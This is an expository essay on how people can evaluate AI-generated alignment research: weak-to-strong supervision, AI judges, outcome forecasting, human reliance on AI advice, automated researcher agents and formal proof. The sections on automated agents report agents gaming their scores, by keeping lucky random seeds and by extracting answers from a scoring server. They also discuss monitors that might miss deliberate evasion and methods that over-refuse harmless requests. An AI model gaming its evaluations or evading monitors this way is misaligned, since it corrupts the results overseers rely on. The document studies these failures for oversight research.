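The student is the strong model after training on the weak labels, and the strong ceiling is the same model's performance after training on correct labels. Suppose a reviewer picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time, the student 72%, and the same model trained on correct labels 80%. The student recovers 12 of the 20 percentage points between the reviewer and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 60%. The PGR is zero if the student only matches the reviewer, and negative if it does worse.

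A student can have a high PGR without being good at the task. A supervisor at 55%, a student at 61% and a ceiling at 65% also give a PGR of 60%, though the student is wrong in almost two cases out of five. When the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling, tiny differences in accuracy change the PGR a lot. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, a student at 79% has a PGR of 50%, and one at 77% has a PGR of −50%.

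Whether a student model can outperform its supervisor depends partly on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a reviewer mislabels a fifth of the proposals she sees. If her mistakes are random, a student may learn the pattern behind her correct labels and become far more accurate than she is. But if her mistakes all come from approving proposals with a leaking comparison group, a student that learned her labels perfectly would make the same mistakes. Its PGR would be zero, but she would think it an ideal reviewer because its labels would always match hers.

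Calculating PGR also requires correct labels, both to score the student and to train the ceiling model. For research proposals, getting those labels requires carrying out the studies. Expert verdicts could substitute, but they are also forecasts.

A developer could instead train on a related task that has known answers. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an AI system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. The system might learn a lot about how models behave. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, it could predict their results perfectly and still design new tests with the same weakness. To find out, the developer would need a way to judge the new tests, which is the ability it was missing to begin with.

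## AI models as judges and as advisers to the reviewer

A reviewer who can't read every proposal could let an AI model choose which ones she sees. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them good, and she has time to read 100. She approves 80% of the good proposals she reads and 10% of the bad ones. A random 100 would contain about five good proposals, so she would approve about four good ones and nine or ten bad ones. If a model picks the 100 and 30 of them are good, she would approve 24 good ones and seven bad ones.

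She has to trust the model's rejections, because the other 20 good ideas are among the 900 proposals she never sees. Spot checks are a weak safeguard, since a random sample of 50 rejects would miss all 20 about a third of the time. She also has to trust that the 70 bad ideas the model let through are not the ones she is most likely to mistake for good ones. If they are, and she passes half of them, she approves 35 bad ideas along with her 24 good ones.

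In one large test of screening, AI ratings contributed only a small part of the benefit. De Freitas and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kireyev and others of 153 innovation contests with over 74,000 submissions. Using a ranking from a statistical model that combined AI and expert ratings, reviewers could find every finalist the sponsors had chosen by reviewing 28.4% fewer submissions than with a ranking by the experts' average score. Most of this reduction came from weighting the experts' ratings better.

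### Finding a planted flaw

It is hard to test whether an AI judge can recognise a sound experiment, because two proposals usually differ in many ways. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) made pairs of proposals that differ only by one flaw. They took experiments from 981 papers that leading machine-learning conferences had singled out, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write each experiment up as a proposal. The model then planned a flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its competitor, and edited it into a copy. A typical proposal is about 1,050 words, and a typical edit changes 2% of the text. After AI models had checked the pairs for errors and giveaways, Ebadian and colleagues removed those that some models solved easily, which left 1,858.

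Each model saw every pair in both orders and got a point only if it chose the original both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer about 8% of them. Opus 4.6 scored only 43%, although it had inserted the flaws.

Some of the flaws aren't real flaws. People with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from the reviewers' verdicts that 86% of the benchmark is valid. A perfect judge who had to guess on the rest would score about 90%, so Opus 5's score is closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. The estimate is uncertain because only one person reviewed each pair.

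The order of the proposals had a large effect on some models. Opus 4.6 changed its choice in 47% of pairs when the order was reversed, and GPT-5.5 did so in 14%. When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first, and Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. A laboratory can still use the effect to identify less reliable answers by asking about each pair in both orders and setting aside any pair on which the answer changes. Opus 4.6 was right both times on 43% of pairs and wrong both times on about 10%, so its consistent answers were right about 81% of the time, compared with 66% for a single answer.

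The models often identified the flaw but gave it too little weight. Ebadian and colleagues examined cases where a model chose correctly when the two versions appeared in one order but picked the flawed version when the order was reversed. They had another model check the reasoning behind the correct choices, and 86% of the time it identified the planted flaw and why it mattered. In one case, a model acknowledged that the flawed design's captions leaked information, but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. In another, a model favoured the flawed design because it followed common practice in the field more closely than the original. A generator that learned from such a judge could earn higher scores by adding procedural detail and appealing to convention.

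On 896 harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the prompt disclosed that one design had a flaw, and better still when it named the type of flaw. Nobody can give a model that information about a real proposal. But the models also improved when they first received separate critiques of each design, with the problems sorted by severity, and a laboratory could provide such critiques.

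A reviewer rarely has a second version of a proposal that differs in only one respect. Ebadian and colleagues therefore also had models score each proposal by itself. Opus 5 gave the original the higher score 68.8% of the time, where chance is 50%, and no model did better. Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate than when it compared the two versions directly.

The benchmark measures only relative soundness, so the original counts as the better proposal even if its question is trivial or its method would fail. Each pair contains one planted flaw, but a real proposal may have several that interact. Ebadian and colleagues also didn't measure how well people do without help, so their results can't show when a reviewer should trust Opus 5 over her own judgment.

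### Predicting which idea will work

A sound experiment can still show that an idea doesn't work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether people and models can predict which of two ideas will work better. They collected pairs of methods, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, from conference papers that had compared them on at least three benchmarks. The method that won on more benchmarks was labelled the better idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the pairs and described each method without its results, and 16 students corrected the test pairs. The share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5% over successive rounds of checking.

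Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises related papers. The system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. But they counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the order of the pair was reversed. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25% under that rule, so the untrained model may have had some skill that its sensitivity to order concealed.

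Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and assigned five to each of five topics. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, and their majority vote was right on only 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%). The system was right on 29 (64.4%), but with so few pairs, its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 78%, so its lead over the researchers is uncertain. Wen and colleagues also picked the best researcher on each topic after seeing the results, and even these five got only 60% right.

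The experts agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues say is similar to agreement among conference reviewers. However, each expert's own vote counts toward that majority. Five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time, so the experts' agreement was only slightly above chance.

The system could have scored well by remembering published results, so Wen and colleagues included in every test pair at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and they limited the search tool to earlier papers. Researchers usually publish methods that beat older ones, so the system could also have scored well by always picking the newer idea. But it was about equally accurate when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it much either.

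Wen and colleagues then had a model suggest other features the system might rely on, such as mathematical complexity, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the feature was more prominent in the winning idea and 68.5% of the time otherwise. Surface features therefore seem to influence its predictions but don't fully explain them.

The strictest test used unpublished projects from the second Stanford study and paired each new idea with a baseline. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), but the 95% interval, about 47% to 80%, includes chance (50%). If most of the new ideas lost to their baselines, always picking the baseline would also have worked well, so a fair test would compare the system with that rule.

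A win on most benchmarks doesn't show that a question was worth asking or that the benchmarks measure the right thing. The training pairs come from published papers, so ideas that failed and were never written up are mostly missing. The system gives a reviewer little to check, because it was most accurate when trained only on the results. When Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48%.

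*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained for the task can match or beat leading models at predicting which research ideas will succeed, when scored against public leaderboards. It doesn't show that the predictions help people choose which ideas to pursue.

### Predicting citations and expert ratings

Benchmarks exist for only some fields, but almost every paper has a citation count. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs of papers, each matching a paper with a far less cited one from the same field and period. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and publication dates. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, the open-source Qwen3-30B, before and after training. An answer again counts only if the model picks the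 right paper whichever one comes first.

| What the model had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The training taught the model something that carries over to newer papers and other measures of success. It also improved accuracy on pairs linked to the same faculty member, so the gain doesn't come only from recognising famous authors or institutions. But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without any special training, too close to the trained model's 82.7% to say which is better.

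Much of the smallest models' improvement may have little to do with taste. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 5.3% before training, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that always chose the first paper would score zero, so this one was probably choosing mostly by position. Some of its rise to 61.9% after training must have come from learning to ignore the order of the papers.

Citations measure how much other researchers use or discuss a paper, which isn't the same as how good it is. A flawed paper can be cited often because its topic is fashionable, and an important one may go uncited for years. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the model correctly predicted that a paper on training algorithms would be cited more than a rival paper, on the grounds that its topic would stay in demand longer. Such reasoning helps predict popularity, but a laboratory that used it to select projects would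 tend to choose popular topics. The abstracts also describe finished work, often including its results, whereas a reviewer of proposals has no results to read.

Some questions, such as whether an argument about AI risk is convincing, have no benchmarks or useful citation counts. For these, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper et al., 2026) collects 951 critiques of short texts on subjects including AI safety, ethics and decision theory. Experts rated whether each critique was clear and correct, how central its target was to the text, and how much it weakened that target (its strength). *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a scoring rule for what appears to be a version of this dataset. The rule multiplies centrality by strength, so an objection with a strength of 0.9 to a side issue with a centrality of 0.2 scores only 0.18.

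Cooper and colleagues found that generally more capable models gave ratings closer to the experts', but that letting a model reason at length usually didn't help. But in *Tampered ML*, more reasoning made every model tested more accurate. A model can work out whether an experiment has a flaw, but how much weight a particular expert gives to an objection may be harder to work out. More reasoning did improve Fable 5's predictions of researchers' preferences in TASTE, though.

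In the version described in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, one person supplied the reference ratings for each critique. A model that matched that person perfectly would repeat the person's mistakes, and no later event would expose them. The ratings could still help a developer find models that notice the same problems as a careful expert, but not models that notice problems the expert missed.

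### People who receive an AI's advice

Many laboratories will show a person an AI's verdict and let them decide. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how people use such advice in a real competition run by MIT Solve, an organisation that supports social ventures. In the first round of a 2024 health challenge, 72 experts and 156 other screeners decided which of 48 entries should advance. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI advice, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with written reasons.

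Screeners with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. GPT-4's written reasons made no significant difference to how often screeners followed its recommendation to pass an entry or to fail it on a factual criterion. But when it recommended a fail on a subjective criterion, where its reasons were harder to check, screeners followed it 12 points more often if it gave reasons. This was equally true of experts and other screeners.

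A later account of the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions. It reports that screeners with AI advice were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when the AI recommended rejection. It also reports some evidence that written reasons led screeners to reject more unconventional entries with high potential. An AI adviser could therefore add to the penalty for novelty that reviewers already impose.

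It is less clear whether the advice improved decisions. In that account, screeners made better decisions with either kind of advice than alone, and adding reasons brought no further improvement. In a newer version, quoted in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. In both versions, reasons made people more likely to follow the advice but did not improve their decisions more than recommendations alone did. The entries had no verifiable right answer, so any measure of a better decision depends partly on further human judgement.

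De Freitas and colleagues describe a likely cause. Screeners who received reasons examined the entries less and overruled the AI less often, even when overruling it would have been right. The effect was strongest for borderline entries. Mouse-tracking data in the first account are consistent with this. Screeners who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it. That doesn't prove that closer attention caused the disagreement, because screeners who already disagreed had a reason to look more closely.

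These results seem to conflict with the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues, in which a critic's arguments helped weak AI judges. But those judges could check an argument for themselves, and the promise of a health entry or a research proposal is much harder to check. GPT-4 is also an old model, and people might have good reason to defer more to a better one.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest withholding the AI's reasons during screening, or having the AI make the strongest case for each idea before anyone scores it. For research proposals, withholding every reason would probably go too far. A reviewer of the lie-detector study, for example, needs to know about the instruction in the appendix. A laboratory could show the reviewer objections that cite a specific passage and leave out general assessments of promise. It could also have her record a verdict before she sees the advice,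 and later check whether the advice improved it. Lane and colleagues tested neither arrangement.

### When the generator and the judge make the same mistakes

An AI judge adds little if it has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the proposals. Suppose the training data led the proposing AI to assume that the lies a model tells on instruction look just like its other lies. It will propose lie detectors trained only on instructed lies. A judge with the same weights, or one that learned from the same papers, is likely to make the same assumption and miss the problem.

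Adding more AI judges doesn't help if they all miss the same errors. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals rest on a false assumption. If three judges each miss 30% of these independently, on average fewer than one of the 20 will get past all three. But if the judges are copies of the model that generated the proposals, and all three overlook the same 18, those 18 will reach the reviewer with unanimous approval.

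The problem can grow when the judge's judgments are also used to train the generator. Tong and colleagues used a citation-trained judge to train a generator that proposes follow-ups to published papers. The generator wrote several ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. Three other AI models then compared the generator's ideas from before and after training, and by majority vote preferred the later ideas 81.5% of the time.

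Tong and colleagues also trained the generator with a judge that had learned nothing from citations, and the three models preferred that generator's ideas 73.0% of the time. Since 50% would mean no improvement, nearly three-quarters of the gain appeared without any citation training. The generator may have learned to propose better research or to write what language models rate highly. As Tong and colleagues acknowledge, nobody carried out the ideas, so the experiment can't separate the two.

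A judge can be useful even if it shares weights with the model that wrote the answer. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critics that helped judges were the same models that had written the answers. A model can catch its own slip on a second reading, particularly if it can test the answer step by step, but it can't supply a fact that it lacks both as writer and as judge.

An AI judge can also make the same mistakes as the reviewer it advises. De Freitas and colleagues point out that a model trained on a panel's past decisions will inherit the panel's biases. If the panel always rejected unfamiliar methods, the model will recommend rejecting them too, and the reviewer may take its agreement as confirmation. De Freitas and colleagues recommend training on later outcomes instead, but rejected ideas usually have no outcomes to train on.

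An independent check needs information that the generator didn't have, such as a new measurement or a paper outside its training data. Looking things up may not be enough, because Shahhosseini and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to favour what they have already learned when a retrieved document conflicts with it.

A developer can also keep one judge, preferably a group of people, out of training. If the training judge's scores rise while the separate judge's stay flat, the generator is probably learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its proposals. This check works only if the two judges have different weaknesses, which the developer can test with proposals whose flaws are known. Suppose each judge misses 30 of 100 flawed proposals. If their errors were independent, they would miss about nine of the same proposals. If they miss 27 of the same proposals,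 the separate judge catches only three of the 30 that the training judge missed.

The known flaws have to come from a source other than the models being tested, such as human mistakes or failed experiments. *Tampered ML* would be a poor source for testing a judge related to Opus 4.6, because that model generated the flaws and did most of the checking. A mistake that Opus 4.6 can't recognise is unlikely to appear in the benchmark.

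## Testing ideas by carrying them out

A reviewer who can't trust either her own judgment of a proposal or an AI's can sometimes have someone carry out the idea and look at the result. Suppose an AI system proposes ten ways to train a chatbot to flatter its users less. A reviewer who understands none of them can still have an engineer or an AI agent try all ten and measure how often each chatbot flatters its users. She doesn't have to predict which method will work, so it matters less that the AI knows more about training than she does.

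When a reviewer tests ideas by carrying them out, she has to choose the measure before anyone sees results, or people may pick whichever measure favours the method they like. The scoring has to use data that the AI that generated the ideas can't see, since a chatbot that has learned the test questions can pass without behaving better elsewhere. Each method also needs the same amount of computing power, or the winner may just be the one that used the most.

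Even a carefully prepared test can mislead. If researchers carried out the lie-detector proposal discussed earlier, the detector could get a perfect score on examples it had never seen, because the instruction to answer falsely would also reveal which of those answers were lies. To expose the flaw, someone has to think of testing the detector on answers collected in another way, which the reviewer didn't think of when reading the proposal.

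Some research can't produce a result in time to be useful. For example, nobody can check a forecast about a much more capable model until that model exists. Experiments also can't show whether one danger deserves more attention than another, or whether a question was worth asking.

### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic has tried this approach on a problem with a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The strong model had about eight times as many parameters as the weak one, and its main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The agents tried to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR), described earlier, which reaches 1 when the strong model does as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

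Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, but could read the others' findings and copy their code. A separate server held the correct answers. An agent could send it predictions any number of times and get back a score.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem, models, data and score, and the agents only had to find ways to raise the score.

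Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. But specific ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse than loose directions. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing time they would otherwise have spent on other approaches. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers did not score their expectations systematically, but these errors fit the earlier evidence that people predict poorly which ideas will work.

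The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some trained the same method with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others extracted correct answers from the server. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels. An agent can learn the correct answer to a question by changing its answer and resubmitting, because its PGR rises by 0.005 if the new answer is right and falls by 0.005 if it is wrong.

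None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. On a second task, which was to check solutions to programming problems, agents ran the code. On a third, which was to check answers to mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was often right. Such shortcuts also worked on the harder questions that Wen and colleagues had set aside to detect them.

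The agents could query the test set without limit, so the PGR of 0.97 is hard to trust. The best method's success on the mathematics and programming tasks is stronger evidence, because the agents hadn't designed it for those tasks. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

Wen and colleagues then tried a third method, whose earlier PGR was 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the range of chance. They suspect they adapted it badly, and one failure isn't enough to conclude that the agents' methods generally stop working at scale. But a laboratory that wants to use such a method in a product doesn't yet have evidence that it will help.

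### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), used a score that was harder to game. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document it is reading. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

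The researchers chose three to five benchmarks for each failure, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark by hand. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero overall, although its ordinary average would be 27%.

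The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. They submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they couldn't extract answers one at a time. They also had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing any result, and another model compared the description with the code. Another benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from the agents.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for each failure and test it further, including in an audit where another AI model invents new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every audit, and their gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

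The choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. When the researchers had agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so on the second it did worse than no training. In a similar test with jailbreaks, some methods scored well by making the model refuse almost everything. A separate check rejected these methods, the worst of which left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests.

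Another check was too weak to support the claim that the methods largely preserved the models' other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly lowered performance on general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following. The methods chosen for five of the failures lowered the instruction-following score by 9.5 to 12 points and still passed, because a test with 200 prompts can't reliably distinguish a drop of that size from chance.

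The audits also suggest that optimising the benchmark scores brings diminishing returns. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7 on a ten-point scale of bad behaviour, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5, and the winner scored 2.1. For deception, the winner was no better than a mid-ranked method. Goodhart's law would predict this, but Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, too few to establish a pattern.

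For comparison with the agents, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on other abilities, so the agents had little to beat there.

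The comparison also favoured the agents because they, unlike the human researchers, could revise their methods after seeing results. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method even shared a core mechanism, training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was.

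Chen and colleagues therefore read the result as support for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining what the agents find. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour, while they paid the researchers $150 an hour. In 30 further runs, agents that started from one of the human ideas did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same human research literature, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

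This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which assigned directions helped. One explanation may be that agents with a good score to follow soon abandon their starting ideas. When the researchers gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The two studies also used different models and problems, so it is unclear how much starting with varied ideas helps.

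### Research without a score to raise

Agents built on the same Opus 4.8 did much worse when nobody gave them a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One asked how a language model's personas are structured and can be controlled. The other asked how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

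Without help, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They said the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reason and drawn conclusions that did not follow.

The agents' initial hypotheses were much like the authors' own, so a reviewer who had seen only the proposals might have approved them. The agents went wrong when they tested these hypotheses on small datasets, many artificial or hand-picked, and gave up on the best hypotheses when the tests failed. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

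In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer working for the agent had made the same objection. These internal reviewers never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of running better experiments. The reviewers had listed serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

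The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways in a run on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also held the agents to a much higher standard, since a paper for a leading conference has to do more than improve on an untrained model.

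Even so, the contrast suggests why a score helps so much. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a weak idea, see a low score and move on, because people had already decided what counted as success. The agents in the case studies had to decide whether a failed test was evidence against the idea or only showed a problem with the test. A laboratory that carries out proposals faces the same decision whenever a first experiment gives a disappointing result.

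### Many pilots or a few full projects

Laboratories rarely have the money to carry out every proposal in full. A pilot (a small, cheap first version of an experiment) can help them choose, depending on how often pilots pass good ideas and reject bad ones.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hours and a full project takes 100 hours, about the average in the second Stanford study. Suppose also that one idea in ten is good and that a full project always shows whether an idea is good. The table compares the average results of several ways to spend the time.

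| Type of pilot | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Pilots run | Full projects | Good ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 5 hours | 70% | 20% | 32 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 5 hours, too many | 70% | 20% | 100 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 5 hours, uninformative | 30% | 20% | 38 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 20 hours, more accurate | 80% | 5% | 30 | 4 | 2.4 |

With 32 short pilots, the laboratory finds more than twice as many good ideas as with none. With 100, it finds fewer than with 32, because 25 ideas pass and it has time to complete only five. When the pilots are uninformative, like the agents' early tests in the case studies, 70% of the good ideas fail them, and the laboratory does hardly better than it would by picking projects at random.

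The longer pilots cost four times as much as the short ones and still do slightly better, because they save the laboratory from carrying out so many bad ideas. A laboratory could therefore gain more by improving its pilots than by running more of them. Some agents seem to work this out on their own. Wen and colleagues found that agents did better when they could plan their own work than when they followed a fixed sequence of steps, partly because the agents that planned their own work tested an idea's main assumption cheaply before training a model in full.

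These averages assume that each good idea has the same chance of passing. Some ideas work only at full scale and would fail almost any pilot. Wen and colleagues report that approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. A laboratory could reserve one or two full projects for such ideas, if someone can explain beforehand why a pilot would mislead. Where a full test takes only 30 minutes, as in the study of alignment failures, pilots save little time.

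### Formal proof

Mathematics comes closest to a test that nobody has to interpret. A proof written in the proof-checking language Lean needs no data and has no measurement error. The computer checks that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier steps. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, so a reader can also check that no gaps remain.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, after giving it roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a typical result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean version so far. OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors.

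Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of one wrong sign. The error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. A referee who read only one of the dependent papers could easily have missed the problem, because the mistake was in another manuscript.

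A Lean check would catch a wrong sign in a proof, but it doesn't show whether the theorem means what people think it means. For example, anyone can prove that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no even primes greater than 2. In a long theorem with many technical conditions, a contradiction between two of them could be much harder to notice. For ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People therefore have to compare the formal statement with the original problem, which takes expertise but usually far less work than following the proof.

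Lean doesn't check whether a result is new or gives credit to earlier work, either. Quartz (2026) reported that the August proofs had no gaps marked "sorry", yet Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that some mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct. A correct proof can also teach readers little. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports doubts about whether the October manuscripts are clear enough for others to build on.

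Someone also has to decide which results matter. For the October release, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A reviewer of research proposals would still have to make this choice even if she could check every claim by machine. She can't check most of them that way, because a claim such as "this detector will catch real lies" is about how models behave and can't be proved from definitions.

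### Judging the work or the system that did it

A person can also judge research by how it was produced. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation and contrasts it with output-focused evaluation, which looks at the work itself. For example, a reader of a physics textbook can try to follow its arguments, or ask who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most people who trust such a book rely mainly on who wrote and reviewed it.

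Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. Detail and consistency are good evidence only if the suspect couldn't have invented such a story, and a much more intelligent suspect could have. Similarly, a polished proposal is better evidence of careful thought when it comes from a student than when it comes from an AI system that can polish any proposal.

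Chen and colleagues used both kinds of evaluation. The hidden benchmarks tested the agents' output, while a monitoring model checked the agents' recorded work, including their reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent had retrained the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these was the method reported for any failure. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor might do much worse against a system that was.

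Reviewers can also use tasks they can check to predict how a system will behave on tasks they can't. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on easy problems, testing it on somewhat harder ones that people can still grade, and using the result to judge how far to trust it on the hardest. Like Clymer's grading scheme, this method fails if the system deliberately misleads people.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. They can test empirical research with experiments and formal research with mathematics or logic. Neither kind of test is available for conceptual research when people have to judge it, so they can only think and argue about it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could check its mathematics and its predictions. In AI safety, conceptual research includes deciding which dangers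 are plausible and whether the evidence about a system supports releasing it.

Carlsmith proposes focusing first on automating research that people can check, then using the automated researchers to find better ways to judge the rest. They could, for instance, plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance let people find them. They could also withhold recent results in string theory from an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use that AI to reach the same results.

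The evidence for the first half of this plan is strongest where people can supply a score. Both Anthropic studies had one, and their agents made fast progress. Carlsmith also hopes to automate empirical research that is judged less by a single number and more by whether an experiment was well designed. The case studies by Kirgis and colleagues are closer to that kind of research, and the agents in them failed. The researchers who graded the agents' papers were confident in their verdicts, which fits Carlsmith's view that people can judge such work. However, this was an easy test of human judgement, because the graders had spent months on the same questions and the papers were plainly poor.

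The second half is harder to test. AI help that lets people find planted mistakes may not help them find mistakes nobody knows about, and Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are harder to run in fields where experts disagree about the answers. Progress could also become uneven. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that failures that appear only over days of work would take much longer to study.

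It still makes sense to start with research that people can check, because mistakes there are easier to find and the results may improve oversight elsewhere. But people can't put off all conceptual judgement until they have better tools. Before they let AI systems do conceptual research, they have to decide whether success on checkable tasks is enough reason to trust the systems with it, and no experiment can settle that in advance.
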